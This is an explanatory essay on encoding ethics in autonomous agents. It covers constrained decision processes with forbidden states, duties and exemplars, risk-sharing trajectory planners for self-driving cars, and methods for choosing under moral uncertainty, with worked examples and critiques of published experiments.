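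The version of Ross's prima facie duties gives each neglected duty a penalty and caps the expected total at a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\phi(s')\le\tau$$

Here $\phi(s')$ is the sum of the penalties for all the duties neglected in $s'$. As in Ross's theory, no duty is absolute, but Ross lets a duty give way only to a weightier one. Under this constraint, a car may neglect its duty of care just to save time, as long as the expected penalty stays within the tolerance. A 1% chance of a penalty of 100 counts the same under the cap as a certain penalty of 1. Svegliato and colleagues define the principle with undiscounted penalties, but the linear program uses discounted counts, so neglecting a duty later uses up less of the tolerance.

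For virtue ethics, the designer supplies sequences of states and actions that moral exemplars followed. The agent may take an action in a state only if an exemplar once took it in that state. (The published formula also caps the discounted count of each allowed action at 1, which would wrongly restrict an agent that has to repeat an action.) The constraint records what the exemplars did but not why, though people do learn virtue partly by imitation. It also checks each state separately, so a car could follow one exemplar to a junction and another from there, ending up on a route that neither would have taken.

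Svegliato and colleagues describe all three as simplified versions that may miss nuances of the theories. Because all three are linear, standard software can find the best policy that satisfies them. By comparison, Makarova and Abbas's method for constraints in deontic logic improves a policy step by step and is only guaranteed to reach a local maximum, so a quite different policy might still be better.

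### The price of morality

A system is "realizable" if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle. If no policy does, Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the system's moral implications, and perhaps to change the model or the ethical context if that is safe.

If the system is realizable, the price of morality is the most that the agent loses by being moral, over all the states it might be in:

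$$\psi=\max_s\big|V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s)-V^{\pi^*}(s)\big|$$

Here $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best moral policy and $\pi^*$ is the best policy when ethics is ignored. In *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, a simulated robot crossing a library has duties to be quiet and keep its distance from people. These duties make its path longer, at a price of 15.2%.

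In the two-speed example, suppose the tolerance is 1. If the car drives fast with probability $p$, its expected penalty is $4p$, so $p$ can be at most 1/4. Its average time is $10p+16(1-p)$ minutes, which falls as $p$ rises. The best policy is therefore to drive fast with probability 1/4, which takes 14.5 minutes on average. Without the ethical constraint the car would take 10 minutes, so the price of morality is 4.5 minutes, or 45%.

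| Where the ethics goes | Setting | Chance of driving fast | Average minutes | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 1.4 minutes per unit | 100% | 10 | 4 |
| In the reward | 1.6 minutes per unit | 0% | 16 | 0 |
| In a cap | Tolerance 0.9 | 22.5% | 14.65 | 0.9 |
| In a cap | Tolerance 1.1 | 27.5% | 14.35 | 1.1 |

With a cap, a small change in the setting has a small effect here. Each extra unit of tolerance still buys 1.5 minutes, but the designer can now read this exchange rate from the result, whereas before it was hidden in the reward. The cap also ignores the stakes of the task. If driving fast saved an hour instead of six minutes, the car would still drive fast only a quarter of the time. That seems right for a passenger who is merely impatient, but not for one who is bleeding to death.

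### Should a moral agent toss a coin?

The best policy in this example is hard to defend to a pedestrian because it chooses at random whether the car drives fast. Driving fast on this road in these conditions should be acceptable either on every drive or on none, since the drives differ only in a random number, and that number doesn't justify an injury.

The best defence probably treats the cap as a limit on total risk. If a city decides how much danger a fleet of cars may create, a lottery uses that allowance efficiently and gives everyone on the road the same chance of meeting a fast car. Lotteries are a familiar way to share a scarce good fairly, but here the passengers get the good while the pedestrians bear the risk.

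An ordinary MDP always has a best policy with a single action for each state. Adding one cap to the linear program can make randomising necessary, but some best solution mixes two actions in at most one of the states the agent visits. Under the duty constraint, one of Svegliato and colleagues' simulated cars chooses at random between normal and high speed on the first road of its route when pedestrian traffic is light.

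A designer could require a single action for each state, and the car would then always drive slowly and take 16 minutes. But this usually makes the best policy much harder to compute, because the program needs yes-or-no variables. Choosing the most frequent action in each state, which Svegliato and colleagues mention as a way to extract a policy, can break the constraint. With a tolerance of 3, the best policy drives fast 75% of the time. Rounding this up to "always fast" gives an expected penalty of 4, which exceeds the tolerance.

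If the car solves the program again at each junction with the full tolerance, it can exceed the original cap many times over. It therefore has to keep track of how much tolerance remains.

### Simulated drives and seven experts

Svegliato and colleagues tested the constraints in a simulated city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. On each road, the car sees light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2, and then drives 10 mph below the limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. The table gives the price of morality on three journeys, relative to a car without moral constraints.

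| Constraint | Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | High speed | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden states | High speed, and normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Exemplar | Cautious speeds | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
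| Exemplar | Cautious speeds, avoiding highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The loss from adding moral constraints ranges from about 7% to 94%, but this range is weak evidence about the moral theories. The longer list of forbidden states produces exactly the same loss as the cautious exemplar, because both lead to normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. The 94% loss comes from an exemplar who avoids highways and places such as the school and the college, which a designer could just as easily have listed as forbidden states. The simulations also can't show whether the cars were safer, since the model contains no collisions.

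In a second experiment, seven experts in planning and robotics, all experienced with MDPs but not with ethics, had to enforce the same rules in two ways, once by changing the reward and once by setting duties, penalties and a tolerance. The car could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic, and it could drive at high speed in light traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic at most once per journey in expectation. Every expert's car followed the rules and was as fast as they allowed when the expert used duties, but most of the cars developed with rewards either broke the rules or were slower than necessary. Development took an average of 24 minutes with duties and 45 minutes with rewards.

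Seven people are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers were testing their own method. The rules also suited that method very well, because "at most once in expectation" is almost a definition of the duty constraint. A reward-maximising car may be unable to reach the best policy under such a rule, just as no exchange rate makes the two-speed car drive fast a quarter of the time. A fairer test would include rules that are easy to express as rewards, such as "accept a small risk only if it saves a lot of time".

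All the experts' duty-based cars averaged exactly one violation, the most the rules allowed. A constrained agent gains nothing by being safer than required, so if two policies are within the tolerance, it takes the faster one even if the other is far safer and only a second slower. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) raises a philosophical objection to learning agents that maximise a non-moral reward under ethical constraints, arguing that without a moral reward function there is no principled basis for calling their behaviour moral. That seems too strong, since people also judge an act by whether it respects limits. But an agent built this way has no reason to do good beyond its limits, so a designer who wants it to help people has to make helping part of its task.

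The same laboratory at UMass Amherst has also tried giving the task priority. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar let an agent reduce harmful side effects only if its performance stays within a fixed "slack" of the best possible. With a slack of 1.5 minutes, the two-speed car would drive slowly a quarter of the time if mixing is allowed, for an expected penalty of 3. Giving the task priority makes sense when the side effects are minor, such as scuffed floors, but not when pedestrians could be injured.

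### When the norms conflict

A hard constraint gives the agent no guidance if its duties can't all be met. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, use weights to deal with this. They write each norm in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until", and give it a weight. Their vacuum-cleaning robot has four norms:

- Keep all rooms clean (weight 1).
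- Don't talk to people while they are speaking (5).
- Don't get damaged (200).
- Don't injure people or allow them to be injured (40,000).

For each norm, the software builds an automaton, a simple machine whose state records what has happened so far that is relevant to the norm. At every step, the robot chooses an action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. When it suspends a norm, the automaton skips that step and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight, discounted by $\gamma=0.99$ per step. The robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty. After an unlucky outcome, it can revise its record of which norms it suspended in the past to find the interpretation of its history with the lowest penalty.

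In one scenario, a puddle that would damage the robot will evaporate in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97 and vacuuming the puddle costs 200, so the robot waits, cleaning the other room in the meantime if it gets dirty. In another, there is broken glass on the floor, and a person enters the room with probability 0.125 per step. Ignoring the glass for one step costs 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up at a cost of 200, even though this damages it.

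If the robot can warn the person, it does so, even though this may interrupt a phone call, and it leaves the glass on the floor forever. The possible interruption has an expected cost of 3.96, and suspending the cleaning norm forever costs $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming. This result depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.995$ instead of 0.99, leaving the room dirty forever would cost 200 by itself, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz say it is debatable whether to discount future wrongs.

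Svegliato and colleagues object that this method can't guarantee ethical behaviour because it uses weights for both the task and the ethics. That is true of the vacuum robot, whose task is one of the norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz also allow a designer to add a separate reward that the agent pursues only after satisfying its norms as well as possible. The task then can't outweigh the norms, but the norms are still traded against each other. Weighting the norms does ensure that the robot always has a policy. If "Always keep all rooms clean" were a hard constraint, the robot would have no policy when someone keeps making messes, because the norm would be impossible to satisfy.

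The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, because the robot can keep or suspend each one. With four norms, every action has 16 versions, and with 20 it has more than a million.

### Planning around other people

A list of forbidden states or duties may protect other people, but it doesn't represent how well their lives are going. Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, add a model of each person or vehicle whose welfare counts, with its possible states and the value of each state to it. They use these models to define three more constraints:

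- Act utilitarianism allows an action if the total expected value for the others is within a tolerance of the highest possible total.
- The Golden Rule forbids an action that lowers any individual's expected value by more than the tolerance.
- The veil of ignorance, after John Rawls, requires the agent's value to be within the tolerance of everyone else's in matching situations. Situations match if they differ only in "veiled" facts, such as who has the right of way.

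These constraints again only loosely resemble the original ideas. Under the Golden Rule, you consider how you would want to be treated, while the constraint based on it only limits losses. The veil constraint fixes the values for other people in advance, so an agent that is better off than the others can comply by making itself worse off, even if this helps nobody.

Nashed and colleagues tested the constraints in a scenario where cars merge from two lanes into one, and each car loses 1 point per time step until it has merged. The car with the right of way can let another car in or continue. Without the constraints, it always continues. The table shows how it behaves under different tolerances. For the veil, the table covers only deterministic policies.

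| Constraint | No policy exists | Always lets others in | Depends on the state | Always continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Never | Below 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | From 3.8 |
| Golden Rule | Never | Never | Below 0.48 | From 0.48 |
| Golden Rule, with added accident risk | Below 0.5 | Never | Never | From 0.5 |
| Veil of ignorance, lane veiled | Below 1.69 | Never | Never | From 1.69 |

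So behaviour doesn't always change gradually under a cap. In the last two rows, a tiny increase in tolerance takes the car from having no permissible policy to behaving as if it had no ethical constraint. Nashed and colleagues see some value in having no policy, because developers must then ask whether to automate the task at all. The utilitarian constraint never prompts this question, since some action always has the highest total, however bad it is. Nashed and colleagues also found that a higher tolerance can change the policy without changing the price of morality, because the price measures only the worst-affected state.

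Both the utilitarian and Golden Rule constraints depend on information about how the car's actions affect others. When Nashed and colleagues replaced this information with uniform probabilities, the car always continued under both constraints, even at zero tolerance, because nothing in its model favored giving way. A designer who models other people carelessly may therefore build a car that acts selfishly while still satisfying its moral constraint.

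### What the agent cannot see

All these planners require the exact current state, but a real car might misclassify heavy pedestrian traffic as light. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, represents this uncertainty as a belief, a probability for each possible state, which the agent updates after every observation. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* proposed in 2016 to treat ethical learning and decision-making as solving a POMDP, so that an agent could act well while still uncertain. Svegliato and colleagues list POMDPs as a possible decision-making model, but their experiments assume full observability.

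The choice of constraint matters more when the agent can't fully observe its state. Suppose the simulated car can't tell light traffic from heavy, and driving at normal speed in heavy traffic is forbidden. If there is always a 20% chance that traffic is heavy, a constraint that rules out any risk of a forbidden state makes the car crawl along every road. A cap on expected penalties would count only 20% of the heavy-traffic penalty, so it could still allow normal speed. Planning is also harder to compute, because there can be infinitely many beliefs and the linear program needs a finite list of states. If the model's probabilities are also unknown, the agent has to learn while it acts, as in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), which applies safe reinforcement learning to real-world traffic scenarios.

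A moral constraint also cannot make up for a model that is too crude, as with the cleaning robot whose state omits the child. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes a power company whose planner sets electricity prices and decides which neighbourhoods to cut off in a shortage. If the model allows only high and low prices, customers may pay the high price when a normal one would have been best. If it merges several neighbourhoods into one, some people lose power unnecessarily.

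## Sharing risk among road users

Svegliato and colleagues' simulated cars could never hit anyone, but a planner for real roads has to estimate how much danger each path poses to each road user.

Much of the debate about self-driving cars has been about trolley dilemmas, in which a car must kill either five people or one. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair defend these cases in a 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. They know that real crashes have uncertain outcomes, but think that including the uncertainty would obscure the moral issue. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, objects that this is inadequate for a book that advises lawmakers, who need to know how much a small chance of death matters and how to compare injuries of different severity. Trolley dilemmas don't help with either question, because everyone in them is certain either to die or to survive.

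*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives an example closer to ordinary driving. A car drives between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving slightly to the right makes the car a little more likely to hit the cyclist, while moving to the left increases its passenger's risk of a collision with the truck. Nobody would notice the difference on a single drive, but a fleet of cars with the same software makes this choice millions of times, and the difference then affects who gets injured.

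### From candidate paths to risks

The best-known planner of this kind comes from Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. It defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm:

$$R=p\cdot H$$

The planner first generates many candidate trajectories, which are paths with a speed at every point. A neural network predicts the most likely path of each other road user, with a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it. The planner then uses these predictions and the shapes of the vehicles to calculate the probability of a collision at each moment.

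Harm is a number from 0 to 1, based on the probability of a serious injury in US crash data. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change a person's velocity. For road user $A$ in a collision with $B$, the change is

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B\,w}{m_A+m_B}$$

where $m$ is mass and $w$ is the relative speed of the two, which the planner calculates from their speeds and the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 36 km/h, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. A logistic curve then converts the change into harm, with separate coefficients for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists.

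Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age, gender and other personal characteristics out of their estimates. This makes the estimates less accurate, since an old person is more likely to die in the same crash than a young one. But a more accurate estimate can lead to worse behaviour. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) discusses a car that hits a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the first is more likely to survive. Such a car would discourage people from wearing helmets.

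Leaving helmets out of the formula doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the formula also uses mass. It favours hitting the heavier of two vehicles, so someone who buys a heavy car for protection loses some of that protection. This seems less unfair than the helmet case, since heavy cars endanger other road users. Unequal treatment can also begin before the system estimates harm. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small.

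### A limit on risk and four ways to share it

The planner next applies a maximum acceptable risk. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed this limit. The limit can't be zero, because every trajectory carries some risk and the car would never move. The car may use a trajectory above the limit only when no valid one is available, and it then considers only risk, ignoring speed and comfort.

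*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* proposes a risk-benefit analysis like the one used to approve medicines. The comparison is imperfect because a patient accepts a medicine's risk to get its benefit, while a car overtaking a cyclist exposes the cyclist to risk without any benefit.

Among the valid trajectories, the car chooses the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, lost time and discomfort. The risk cost is a weighted sum of four terms:

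- Total risk is the average of everyone's risk.
- Inequality is the average difference in risk between two people.
- The worst-off term is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1.
- The responsibility term is a discount on the risk of people who are themselves responsible for the danger.

Suppose the car between the truck and the cyclist has two candidate trajectories and would drive slightly slower on the one near the truck. The numbers below are invented, and chances and risks are per million passes. We assume that hitting the cyclist wouldn't hurt the passenger.

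| Person | Near the cyclist: chance × harm | Risk | Near the truck: chance × harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 40 × 0.5 | 20 | 120 × 0.4 | 48 |
| Truck driver | 40 × 0.1 | 4 | 120 × 0.1 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 100 × 0.6 | 60 | 60 × 0.5 | 30 |
| Total | | 84 | | 90 |

The trajectory near the cyclist has the lowest total risk. The trajectory near the truck is better for protecting the worst-off, because the greatest possible harm is 0.5 instead of 0.6 and the greatest individual risk is 48 per million instead of 60. It is also better for equality, with an average difference in risk of 24 instead of about 37. If the maximum acceptable risk were 50 per million, the car would rule out the trajectory near the cyclist before comparing the two.

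These results are sensitive to small errors. If the chance of hitting the cyclist on the nearer trajectory were 110 per million instead of 100, the two totals would be equal. To measure such a small probability to within about 10%, researchers would need to observe about a million similar passes, including roughly a hundred collisions. Geisslinger and colleagues account for uncertainty about where other road users will go, but not for the chance that the car has misjudged where they are now.

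The weights are just as important, and they are harder to interpret than they look. The worst-off term leaves out probability, so at $\gamma=1$ it would be 0.6 for the trajectory near the cyclist, more than 20,000 times the average risk of 28 per million. At $\gamma=20$ it falls to 37 per million. Equal weights therefore don't give the terms equal influence unless $\gamma$ is also chosen carefully.

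Averaging also has the strange side effect that the car would give up less time to protect the same cyclist when more people are nearby. With 30 people instead of three, the cyclist's risk counts a tenth as much in the total-risk term, while the penalty for lost time stays the same.

The responsibility discount is meant to discourage behavior such as stepping in front of a car because you know it will stop. It applies to people who break traffic rules or who had room to avoid the collision. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small discount that depends on their vehicle's mass. If the cyclist had broken a rule and the discount were 50%, the totals would be 54 and 75, which would strengthen the case for driving near the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that a pedestrian who runs into the road may be running for their life, which the car can't detect.

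(As printed, the formula divides the total risk by the number of people but not the discount. With three people and a 50% discount, the car would gain by endangering the rule-breaker. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent this, so the discount presumably needs the same division.)

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can conflict. They do conflict, as the example shows, but that isn't necessarily a fault. Any single principle here has bad results in some cases, and weighting the principles is a way to limit those results. However, someone then has to justify the weights to the people who bear more risk. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus on the weights, but also suggest that individual users might choose them. That would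 let passengers decide how much danger to impose on cyclists, who have no say.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems. Some come from recorded traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The other road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car, so it may have to avoid a vehicle that would slowly drive into it from behind. They therefore left out the responsibility term.

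The article weighted the three remaining terms equally. Geisslinger's dissertation instead used weights from a survey: 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. It also tested each term separately, along with a selfish planner that minimises only its own car's risk and a baseline that ignores risk. The table shows the total harm from all simulated accidents.

| Planner | Its own car | Other vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Everyone |
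|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three terms | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduces harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% but total harm by only 2%, because it mostly shifts harm to people in vehicles. Its own passengers bear some of the increase, but harm to people in other vehicles rises more, from 3.16 to 4.23.

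Most of the benefit seems to come from counting other people's risk at all. Minimising total risk alone protects pedestrians and cyclists nearly as well as the combination does, and works slightly better overall. The worst-off term alone does badly, even for pedestrians and cyclists, because a planner using it would accept a likely moderate injury to avoid a very unlikely severe one. Equality protects pedestrians and cyclists best but increases total harm by about a third compared with the selfish planner, since a planner can reduce inequality by making the safest people less safe.

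The small differences are weak evidence because there were few accidents and the scenarios are much harder than normal traffic. Even the winning planners in CommonRoad's 2023 competition solved only 36% of the problems in one phase and 50% in the other. Geisslinger also found that the selfish and ethical planners usually choose very similar trajectories, so a passenger could hardly tell which planner was in use.

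### Costs, constraints and double yellow lines

Gerdes and Thornton doubt that a car should estimate injuries at all, since it often can't be sure what its sensors have detected. They propose a different approach, which Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*, apply to a vehicle controller. The controller chooses steering and braking to minimise a cost such as

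$$J=C_1\sum_i e(i)^2+C_2\sum_j|\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)|$$

where $e(i)$ is the car's distance from its intended path at moment $i$ and $\delta$ is the steering angle. A higher $C_2$ makes the car steer more smoothly but follow the path less closely.

As in a decision process, a designer can add a moral consideration as another cost or as a constraint. Gerdes and Thornton compare costs to consequentialism and constraints to deontology. They make avoiding collisions a constraint, because no gain in comfort should justify a collision. They treat traffic laws as costs, because drivers already balance them against other aims, for example when crossing a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car.

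In their simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and blocks the road for others too. If crossing a boundary is penalized but allowed, the car can pass on the left when there is no oncoming traffic, or use the shoulder when it can't see far enough ahead. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) describes tests of such choices with a real vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

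When the car can't satisfy every constraint, the controller replaces the constraints with very large penalties. The penalty is largest for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, followed by hitting another vehicle and then any other object. This ranking is easy for the public to understand, and applying it only requires identifying the kind of thing the car might hit. But the ranking doesn't account for how hard the impact would be, so the car might crash violently into a van to avoid brushing a cyclist at walking pace. Gerdes and Thornton accept that some outcomes will be worse than necessary in order to give human life a clear priority.

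The constraint also assumes the car can identify which trajectories lead to a collision. If every trajectory has some chance of one, the designer has to decide which chances are small enough to ignore. The supposedly absolute rule then depends on a maximum acceptable risk, much as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does.

Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law, arguing in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that an automated car should break the law only to avoid a collision. For example, it could cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist when the oncoming lane is clear, but it could not speed just because other drivers do. Hölzer recommends braking rather than swerving as the default when a crash is imminent. This keeps the car from swerving into someone who was not in danger, although the vehicle behind may still hit it.

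### From simulation to the road

The newest planner of this kind also accounts for how well other people can predict the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The planner has the car's intended path and may calculate a low risk, but the other driver doesn't know what the car will do. The planner therefore estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's. It can minimise the car's risk ("egoistic"), the others' risk ("altruistic") or the average of the two ("collective").

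They ran 683 scenarios, each with seven settings. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the car's risk by 7.5–8.7% and reduced the risk per other road user by 8.4–22.3%. The altruistic planner did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others safer than the collective planner did. When others could predict the car well, the collective planner merged more assertively and travelled slightly further than the egoistic one, an average of 94.2 metres compared with 92.6.

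The percentages describe calculated risk, which is also what the planner minimises, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. The simulated drivers also never reacted to the car. Being unsure what a car will do makes someone more likely to be hit only by changing how they respond, so the simulation couldn't show this effect.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for ignoring differences between the two sides of a collision. The criticism is fair for uncertainty but not for harm, since the earlier formula already gives the lighter party the larger change in velocity.

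Other recent work also focuses on everyday driving. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert wanted cars to adjust how they merge and cross junctions to protect vulnerable people. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) argues that choices such as how closely to follow and when to yield together determine public safety.

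Road tests have been limited. Thornton also tested a speed controller for pedestrian crossings on a closed course, where it adjusted the car's speed to the estimated probability that someone would cross. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner had been validated only in simulation when their university, the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), announced that it would test the software on its research vehicle EDGAR.

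Companies have at least considered similar methods. A patent awarded to Google in 2015 describes how a car stuck behind a truck could weigh the risk of changing lanes against the benefit of seeing the traffic light better. The patent doesn't show that any car uses the method, and no carmaker or robotaxi operator appears to have said publicly that its cars use an ethical formula to distribute risk among road users.

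## Choosing when moral theories disagree

Even if a car could calculate the exact probability of every collision on every path, it would still have to decide whether a low total risk matters more than protecting the person in most danger. Ibo van de Poel's *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025) defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about which moral theory is right, and observes that the literature on imposing risks on others has neglected it.

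*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) argues that an agent should, where possible, treat doubt about morality much like doubt about facts. The agent would average how choice-worthy each option is across moral theories, weighted by its confidence in each theory. The paper argues against simply following the most credible theory or choosing the option most likely to be right. Suppose a designer is 60% confident in a theory on which a certain lie is harmless and 40% confident in one on which it is a grave wrong, and telling the truth has almost no downside. Under either of those rules, the designer would tell the lie, despite risking a grave wrong for almost no benefit.

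### Expected choiceworthiness

The choiceworthiness $W_t(a)$ of an action $a$ is a number for how good or bad the action is according to theory $t$. The agent's credence $c(t)$ is its degree of confidence in the theory, and the credences sum to 1. The expected choiceworthiness of the action is

$$EC(a)=\sum_t c(t)\,W_t(a)$$

and the agent takes the action with the highest result.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small firefighting robot in a burning corridor with two doors. Through the right door, the robot can see a collapsed person who will die unless it controls the flames. The left door is closed. Four people live behind it, and there is a 50% chance that they are still inside. The robot has time for only one room.

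The 50% is uncertainty about the facts, which each theory handles in its own way. The expected number of lives is two on the left and one on the right, so the robot's utilitarian theory favours the left. Its deontological theory includes a near-absolute duty to save someone in immediate danger, so it favours the right. The robot's credence in utilitarianism is 0.99.

| Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Expected choiceworthiness |
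|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is 99% confident in a theory that favours going left. With these numbers, it follows deontology whenever its credence in deontology is above about one in 9,000. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

The deontological numbers may be too big. If we divide them by 1,000, the robot goes left. The original and smaller numbers rank the rooms the same way, and it's hard to say what would make either set correct. A utilitarian can count lives, but the −10,000 is a stand-in for the force of an obligation. Expected choiceworthiness needs a common scale for the two theories, and there may not be one.

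Szabo and colleagues assume that the scale exists and change the averaging instead. One of their rules discards the most extreme verdicts on each action, up to a fixed share of the credence at each end. With a share of 10%, the deontological verdicts drop out and the robot goes left. Another rule compares the median verdicts, weighted by credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that under expected choiceworthiness, a theory with arbitrarily small credence can dominate if its numbers are extreme enough, and that this never happens under the median rule. But under the median rule, a theory with more than half the credence always wins. With 51% credence in utilitarianism and 49% in deontology, the robot would still go left, however grave a wrong that might be according to deontology.

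How bad fanaticism is depends on what a credence measures. Szabo and colleagues mostly treat it as the share of a society that supports a theory, in which case it seems undemocratic for 1% of people to decide what the robot does. But if a credence measures one person's uncertainty, a 1% chance of doing something monstrous may be a good reason to hold back. The problem also arises outside moral uncertainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, both consequentialists and non-consequentialists risk letting tiny probabilities with enormous stakes dominate their decisions.

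The newest work on this robot, Szabo and Modgil's *Accounting for Context* (2026), lets the credences vary with the situation. In its example, the left room contains scarce insulin that could save many patients in a country under blockade, and the right room contains one unconscious patient. The value of the insulin depends on the course of the blockade, which a small robot can't forecast reliably. For each action, Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in each theory by a reliability score and rescale the results to sum to 1. If the utilitarian verdict on the left room has a reliability of 0.1, a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism falls to 0.13 for that room and stays at 0.6 for the right room.

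A robot that does this can choose an option that all its theories rank below another. In Szabo and Modgil's example, the left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under one theory, and they score 4 and 3 under another. After the adjustment, the left room scores 2.2 and the right room 2.61. Szabo and Modgil defend the result as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

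I doubt this defence works. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, its preference for the left room is as strong as before, but the left room now wins by 1 to 0. Such a shift never changes the decision under ordinary expected choiceworthiness, but it does here because each room has its own set of weights. The trouble seems to come from mixing the two kinds of doubt. A bad forecast of the blockade is a reason to be less sure how many lives the insulin will save, not to be less sure of utilitarianism.

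### Letting the theories vote

Multi-objective learning can find the efficient trade-offs among several rewards, but another method has to choose one of them. An agent can do this by giving each moral theory a vote, even if the theories share no scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) adopt the principle of "proportional say", which holds that a theory's influence should depend on the agent's credence in it and not on the size of the numbers the theory uses. They built two voting systems and used them to train agents on small grid versions of the trolley problem.

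In the first, Nash voting, the theories are treated as competing players, each with the same budget of votes for a whole episode. At each step, each player uses some of its budget to cast votes for or against the available actions. The agent multiplies each player's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. During training, each player learns to use its budget to get the highest total value by its own theory's measure.

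The second system, variance voting, leaves no room for tactics. The program calculates $Q_i(s,a)$, the total choiceworthiness that theory $i$ can expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy. It converts these numbers to a common spread and picks the action with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the credence, $\mu_i(s)$ is the theory's average over the actions in that state, and $\sigma_i$ measures how far its numbers typically spread around that average, over all the states the agent meets. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by 1,000 therefore changes nothing.

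The ordinary switch case has $X$ people on the main track and one on the side track. Deontology here counts only harm that the agent causes. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won no matter how large $X$ was, because each theory used its whole voting budget on the only decision. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown, the theories saved votes if little was at stake in the first, so the number of people affected the outcome. Under variance voting, the number of people affected the outcome even when there was only one decision.

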